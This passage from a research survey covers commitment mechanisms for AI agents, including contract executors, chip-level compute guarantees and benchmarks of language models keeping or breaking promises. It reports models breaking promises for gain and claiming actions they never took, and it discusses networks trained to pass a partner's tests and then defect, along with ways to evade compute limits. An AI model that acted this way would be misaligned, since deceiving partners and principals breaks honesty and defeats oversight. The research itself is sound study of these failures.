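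The assumptions concern the Airlock and the outside world instead of the agent's intentions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that 2,100 is less than 2,000 |
| The models cover everything that can happen | A hotel adds a charge that the booking model omits |
| The control program keeps to the contract | It waits too long before starting the refund |
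| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes a request after the proof check |
| The records remain accurate | A hotel cancels a room that the records still show as held |
| The clauses protect what the parties specified | The budget clause omits a type of spending |
| The agent cannot act outside the Airlock | The agent still has the password to the family's bank account |

Both sides use remote attestation to check the Airlock's software, so a forged attestation could undermine the contract before the agent acts. The hotels, the bank and the consulate also have to behave as assumed in the models and records. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties write down who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails.

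The proofs of these guarantees are strong evidence about the design, and Ciliberto and colleagues provide a version in Lean that a computer can check. They have not yet tested whether agents can find the necessary proofs quickly enough, or whether people can write such contracts at a reasonable cost. The paper covers only one agent under one contract. The deposit protects both the agency and the family, but the theorems do not cover two agents that each act under a promise to the other. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources, and chains of subcontracts, to a second paper.

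### Chips that bind their owners for a fixed term

The Airlock controls one agent's access to particular tools. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a similar control into AI chips, so that companies and states can make promises about how they will use the chips. For example, two rival developers might each promise not to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation.

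Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor that handles everything entering or leaving the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processors would sign records of the work done and combine them. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a model, their guarantee processors could certify that the total was below 10 without revealing anything more.

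A developer could then make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment by choosing a set of rules and a term. The guarantee processor would block any work that broke the rules. The owner could not cancel the rules before the term ended, and others could verify that the rules were in force.

A fixed-term commitment has a known last round, so a developer could prepare to break the limit on the day its commitment expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers promise to renew early. If each commitment lasts 12 months and developers renew whenever 6 months remain, a rival that fails to renew gives at least 6 months' warning.

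It is also hard to make a chip's commitment depend on a rival's. Petrie and colleagues propose that developers take turns binding a few chips at a time. If each has 1,000 chips and binds 100 per turn, neither will ever have bound over 100 more chips than the other. This replaces one risky exchange with a series of smaller ones, in which each side can stop if the other does.

The commitment would cover only chips with these controls. Their owner could still use chips without them, and a state with its own factories could make more. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect inspections, monitoring of chip factories and ordinary intelligence work to remain necessary. A guarantee processor also cannot detect whether someone searching a computer system for weaknesses intends to repair or exploit them. Developers might also evade limits on model size by training several smaller models and combining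 them.

In April 2025, this technology was still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected strong physical security and the necessary software to take several years, and early versions to be less secure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out technical options for building it, and *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses its use in international agreements. Designers could start from the encryption and attestation that some chips already offer. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, recommends a publicly backed research programme to develop hardware of this kind.

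### What the parties meant and what the network will do

An executor enforces the terms it receives, even if they don't express what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. Their own travel contract has a similar gap, since its formal goal requires a booking for each night and a granted visa but does not require the three hotels to be in the same town.

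One proposal is to have other AI agents check a contract before the parties sign it. These agents would translate the clauses back into ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that nobody would want. This could catch many mistakes, although the parties would still have to recognise which outcomes they don't want. Contracts that rely on an AI model's ratings have another weakness, because a hotel, for example, could write its description to suit the model instead of its guests.

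Attestation can confirm which neural network is running, but the network could still deviate in ways its partner cannot detect. For example, it may have been trained to pass the partner's tests and then defect. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that such training cannot defeat is a very difficult open problem. Guarantee processors might be able to verify that no such training took place, but Petrie and colleagues expect this to be hard without revealing private details.

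The Airlock blocks forbidden actions whatever the network is like, but the family still depends on the network's choices among the actions the clauses allow. An agent that found good value in every trial could still spend the full 2,000 euros on hotels rated exactly 7 that pay the agency a commission. The Airlock would release the 300 euros once the consulate had granted the visa.

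## Experiments with language-model agents

The programs that Christoffersen and colleagues trained needed long practice in each game before they could use its contracts. A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and start playing, so researchers can test one model under many mechanisms and compare the results.

Experiments on broken agreements are older than language-model agents. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), János Kramár and colleagues built learning agents for Diplomacy, a game in which seven countries negotiate and then move at the same time. Agents that could agree on joint plans beat agents that couldn't, but they were vulnerable to others that broke agreements when doing so benefited them. The agents that broke agreements lost much of their advantage when the other agents punished them. *Commitment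 To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) reports that contracts were tested in the video game Minecraft in 2023, but that these contracts still worked by changing the agents' rewards. In newer experiments, language models write contracts themselves and can break some of their promises.

### Four mechanisms in four games

Tewolde and colleagues told every model in their benchmark, CoopEval, to maximise its own points. The models played the running dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict between private and joint gain:

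- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both players get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Both get 5 if both name 5, but each would gain by naming 4 instead, and the same reasoning takes them down to 2.
- **Trust Game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. Investing and sharing gives each of them 10. If the second player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. A first player that expects this does not invest, and both end up with 4.
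- **Public Goods Game.** Three players have 1 unit each. Every unit they contribute grows to 1.5 and is divided equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit. All three get 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.

The benchmark includes six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The others are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible line-up three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They rely on totals across line-ups because three runs provide little evidence about any single one.

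Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round, well above the dilemma's threshold of 1/2, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each model saw its partner's recent games. In one of the two versions, it also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the models voted on the proposals. Each model then decided whether to use the winning design, which meant delegating to the mediator or accepting the contract.

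To combine the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 what they get if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediators** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
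| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column imitates a market in which principals switch to models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares, and the better-scoring ones gain share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection eliminates GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average falls. When there is a mechanism, selection eliminates models that use it badly. For example, GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 with mediators, while both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply this method to reputation, because partners change constantly, so there is no separate payoff for each pair of models.

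The models did not change during selection, so the scores near 1 mean that the models that did best under these mechanisms cooperated with one another, not that poor cooperators learned to do better. A model's ranking also depended on the mix of models it played with. With contracts in the Public Goods Game, Qwen3-30B ranked second when all models had equal shares but finished second from last, because its advantage disappeared as the other models' shares changed.

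A single model can score above 1 by gaining at the others' expense. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that occasionally defected. Claude's score rose to 0.80 after selection made those models rarer.

### Why equal power gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the more detailed form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation. But the players still have to settle on the cooperative equilibrium rather than universal defection, and the mechanisms differ in how much they require of each player.

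One competent contract proposal can be enough for the whole group, because even a weak model has an easy choice once a contract is in force that makes cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others do. Models proposed such contracts 94 per cent of the time in the Public Goods Game and 81 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Models also designed workable mediators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best whatever the others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". These failures explain why contracts did better than mediators when the models were mixed equally, but not after selection had removed the weaker ones.

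The problems with reputation began in the first round. In the Traveler's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, every model except Gemini defected between 50 and 100 per cent of the time before anyone had a record. Later partners saw those defections and usually defected in turn. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, so a good record did not help. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing.

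They also varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under reputation, the models cooperated more when the chance was lower, although a lower chance gives an agent less reason to protect its reputation. The models also cooperated more when shown fewer past rounds. Both results suggest that the models struggled to interpret long histories, rather than working out that defection would benefit them. Under repetition, neither change made much difference, as one might expect when every value tested is above the threshold.

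The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for selfish reasons. GPT-5.2 classified the justifications they gave for each decision, and the most common were their own payoff and the search for an equilibrium. These justifications may not reveal what caused a choice, but they are consistent with the fact that the models almost always defected when there was no mechanism.

In a stag hunt, players who expect each other to cooperate have no reason to defect. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, particularly in harder games.

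### Promises that a model can break

The software in CoopEval carried out every contract and mediator's rule, so no model could break a commitment. Wyse and colleagues tested promises that models could break. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a 4-by-4 board. The players, Red and Blue, both start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Most squares are red or blue, and a player must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. Red begins with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has 2 green chips for the start and goal squares.

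A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left, and otherwise gets nothing. The shortest route uses 6 of a player's 16 chips, so the two players can earn at most 140 points together.

The players cannot hand over chips in advance. Instead, Red might promise to pay when Blue enters a red square, in return for the same help on a blue one. When Blue gets there, Red can refuse and keep a chip worth 5 points. Wyse and colleagues paired each of six models with a copy of itself on 80 boards, and then repeated the games with contracts that a program enforced:

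| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Joint reward, no contract | Joint reward, coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| **All models** | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 |

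Joint reward is expressed as a share of the maximum. A promise also counts as broken if the player has run out of the chips needed to keep it, so the rates don't distinguish bad faith from bad planning.

To make a coded contract, the players first negotiate which squares each will supply chips for. Another model, also Qwen3-235B, turns the agreement into a structured list, which both players must accept. When a player enters a listed square, the program automatically takes the chip from that player's partner. If the partner doesn't have the chip, it loses its entire score.

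The contracts reduced the overall rate at which the models broke their other promises only from 32 to 29 per cent. They helped mainly by making such promises less necessary, so players made 38 per cent fewer of them. The two Llama models, which already earned a lot without contracts, gained nothing from them.

The temptation to break a promise is especially clear on boards where both squares next to the goal are red. Blue needs Red's help at the end, when Red may no longer need anything from Blue. Players in Red's position broke 30 per cent of their promises at that point. Under another kind of contract, a player could agree to give its partner up to 20 points for help finishing. This gave Red a reason to help, and the rate fell to 21 per cent.

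### When ordinary language made things worse

Wyse and colleagues also tested contracts in ordinary language. The players negotiated as before, but nobody turned their agreement into a list. Qwen3-235B reread the whole conversation at each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with coded contracts, 61 per cent with no contract, and 46 per cent with ordinary-language contracts.

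The ordinary-language and coded contracts both covered roughly 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed help with two, so under either contract they usually had to make further promises. Players with coded contracts proposed 3.0 of these per game and accepted 1.4, while those with ordinary-language contracts proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When models declined to trade, they mentioned the existing contract in their reasoning 94 per cent of the time if it was in ordinary language and 74 per cent if it was in code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the vaguer agreement. An incomplete contract can therefore leave the parties worse off than having no contract if they treat it as complete.

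Misreading by the judge is a less likely explanation. Of 1,155 moves it approved under these contracts, it approved only 3 wrongly, though this count excludes any covered moves it wrongly rejected.

On half of the 80 boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. Without contracts, no game on these boards left both players better off than if they had not dealt with each other. Coded contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to Red's. Both players were better off in only 6 per cent of these games, or 10 per cent with contracts that transferred points.

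Private information protected the weaker player, because a model that knew how badly its partner needed help demanded more in return. When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips and best routes, Red, the stronger player, negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't.

These results come mostly from older models. Each model played only against itself, so the experiment did not test how a model like Haiku would fare against one that broke most of its promises. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each kind of contract. The players also never met again, so they had no reputation to protect.

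### Models that read each other's programs

Commitment through readable code depends on the other agent understanding that code. In a 2013 tournament, each program received its opponent's code, but the top three programs ignored it and played at random, as Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. Language models may be better at understanding an opponent's code.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all of 10 rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent, so it was not just recognising famous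 strategies by name. Weaker models were much more accurate when they reasoned step by step. For example, Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40 to 80 per cent.

An agent that misjudges one program in eight takes a considerable risk in a one-shot deal. Moreover, the strategies came from a research library, and their programmers were not trying to fool a reader.

In a second experiment, one model, Kimi K2, wrote all the programs. Two agents each submitted a program, the programs played 10 rounds, and the agents then read each other's code and wrote new programs. They did this 10 times. One group of agents was told only to maximise their payoff, a second was told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was allowed to deceive. The agents played both the repeated dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains 1 by picking up a coin of either colour,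 but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

Agents with permission to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection among the three kinds, the plain payoff maximisers took over completely in the Coin Game. In the repeated dilemma, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

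The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the 10 matches and much less afterwards. In the dilemma they became simpler and began to resemble tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation over the 10 rounds of a match without reading any code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models can reach the kind of cooperation that Tennenholtz's program achieves in a single round. The models evidently can write programs that react to an opponent, since GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of the programs after the first match as showing no response to the opponent's previous program.

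### Strategies written in plain language

Glass replaces the programs with short documents in plain English. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally or takes them all. The dictator reads the other player's strategy before choosing. Claude Opus 4.6 interprets the dictator's strategy and outputs the decision, acting as a referee with no payoff of its own.

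A player's utility from receiving *v* units is ln(1 + *v*), so extra units matter less to a player that already has many. Sharing gives each player 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the other player 0. A dictator that shares therefore gives up only 0.68, and the other player gains 3.43. A player benefits from sharing with as many as five others if that persuades one more player to share with it in return.

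Glass ran a tournament among nine strategies, in which each played both roles against every strategy, including itself. These five show the range:

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share only with a strategy that would share with this one | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators, but not with those that share with everyone | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
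| **Generous** | Always share | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.43 |

Selfish did worst because only Generous shared with it. Generous lost to strategies that exploited its sharing or treated it as a subsidy to defectors. For each of six strategies, another strategy in the tournament always did at least as well and sometimes better. This was not true of the other three, which were Mirror, the coalition and Chivalry.

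When Mirror meets itself, its rule allows two consistent outcomes: both copies share or both take. Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity for two FairBots, but nothing in the text resolves it for Mirror, and Claude Opus chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 later judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with Claude Opus on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The disagreements were all about other pairings, so all three models chose sharing for Mirror against itself. Agents that depend on such a referee need to know that it will keep resolving this ambiguity in favour of sharing.

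Strong selection led to two different stable populations. In one, the population was split equally among Mirror, the coalition and another conditional strategy, and Generous died out. In the other, Chivalry protected Generous, and the coalition nearly disappeared. About 80 per cent of random starting mixtures led to the first.

The game does not test whether players keep their commitments, which is the hardest part of commitment. The referee applies each document faithfully, so no player can publish Mirror and then act like Selfish. The results also depend on which nine documents entered. A strategy that reacted only to Mirror's exact text could change the ranking.

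### Promises that no tool can keep

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that promise something they have no means of doing. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it makes such a promise when it says "I'll remind you tomorrow." These promises fail even when the agent has no temptation to break them. Tang and colleagues note that language models also break feasible promises for gain, as reported in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Jerick Shi and colleagues, 2026).

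Tang and colleagues gave each model 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder, call back or remember an allergy. They counted three kinds of failure: promising the impossible, claiming to have done something it had not done, and promising something feasible without using the tool that would make it happen. Without tools, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of replies overall. The rates were 35 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B, 38 per cent for Gemma 4 12B, 50 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 per cent for Ministral 3 14B.

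GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies, usually because it explained what it could not do. It also judged all the replies, including its own, and ran under different settings, so the comparison with the open models is only approximate. Human annotators rejected some of the failures it had flagged in the open models' replies. Even allowing for all such disagreements, those models failed in at least 31.5 per cent of cases.

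Access to a scheduler reduced the open models' failures to 14.8 per cent. Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies, with these results for the open models:

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Rise in needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46% | 15% | – |
| **State what the agent can do between messages** | 25% | 15% | 2 points |
| **Tell it to schedule an action or promise nothing** | 5% | 10% | 9 points |
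| **Check each reply and rewrite bad ones** | 3% | 2% | 1 point |

Rewriting looks best, though the same checker that selected the bad replies also scored the new ones. Rewriting removes an unsupported promise from the reply but doesn't set the promised reminder.

The promises here are made to human users, and the requests are short. About half came from templates, and the models failed more often on these than on requests from real collections. But the method would also be useful to an agent dealing with another agent. Whether a promise is empty depends only on the speaker's tools and on when the speaker will run, so a partner that knows both can reject the promise without waiting for a breach.

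### Who can release an agent from a promise?

In Singh's account of commitments, only the creditor, or someone authorised by the creditor or the rules of the setting, may release the debtor. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow this rule in a workplace chat. In a typical case, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. Someone later cancels the request: Alice, a colleague she has put in charge, another colleague, her manager or a bot. The assistant must then keep the promise, drop it or ask Alice.

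The researchers built 1,440 such episodes and reported results for 1,080 of them. Without any stated policy about who may cancel, the six models made these errors:

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Acted after a valid cancellation | Dropped it, without asking, on an unauthorised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| **Gemma 4 12B** | 8% | 53% | 19% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 64% | 32% | 61% |
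| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 36% | 21% | 58% |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 17% | 0% | 28% |

The last column combines open cancellations, hints and notices from bots. When an ordinary colleague plainly told the assistant not to go ahead, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise 89 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 83 per cent. The first column indicates that some of these cases were ordinary failures to act, but most were not. Llama's rate in the last column is no higher than its ordinary rate of dropping promises.

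Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma usually made the opposite error. They acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room a few messages later, when the agenda was ready. In another test, Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all. Five of the models obeyed the colleague at least 67 per cent of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol did so 8 per cent of the time.

The models had nothing to gain from these errors, so a deposit or fine would not obviously prevent them. Rivals could also exploit the errors. If an agent has promised to deliver goods to A, a competitor in the same channel might get it to break the promise just by telling it not to bother, and the agent's principal would pay the damages.

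A paragraph stating who may cancel a promise reduced the rate of unauthorised releases in the two strongest models, from 28 to 1 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 64 to 21 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. It did little to stop Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma from acting on cancelled promises, and GPT-6 Luna's rate of doing so rose from 21 to 49 per cent.

Those models needed a record of what had happened to the promise. Reminding them only of whom they owed it to could make them perform worse. With such a reminder, Gemma acted on cancelled promises 74 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent, because the reminder still listed them as open. Wei and colleagues then let the models keep their own ledger of each promise, its creditor and its current status. These errors fell to 6 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, 4 per cent for Gemma and zero for GPT-6 Luna, although Llama improved little.

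Without the policy, however, the models also entered unauthorised cancellations in the ledger in 42 to 85 per cent of the relevant cases and then acted on them. The ledger and the policy worked best together. GPT-6 Luna handled 49 per cent of episodes correctly with the policy alone, 43 per cent with the ledger alone, and 83 per cent with both.
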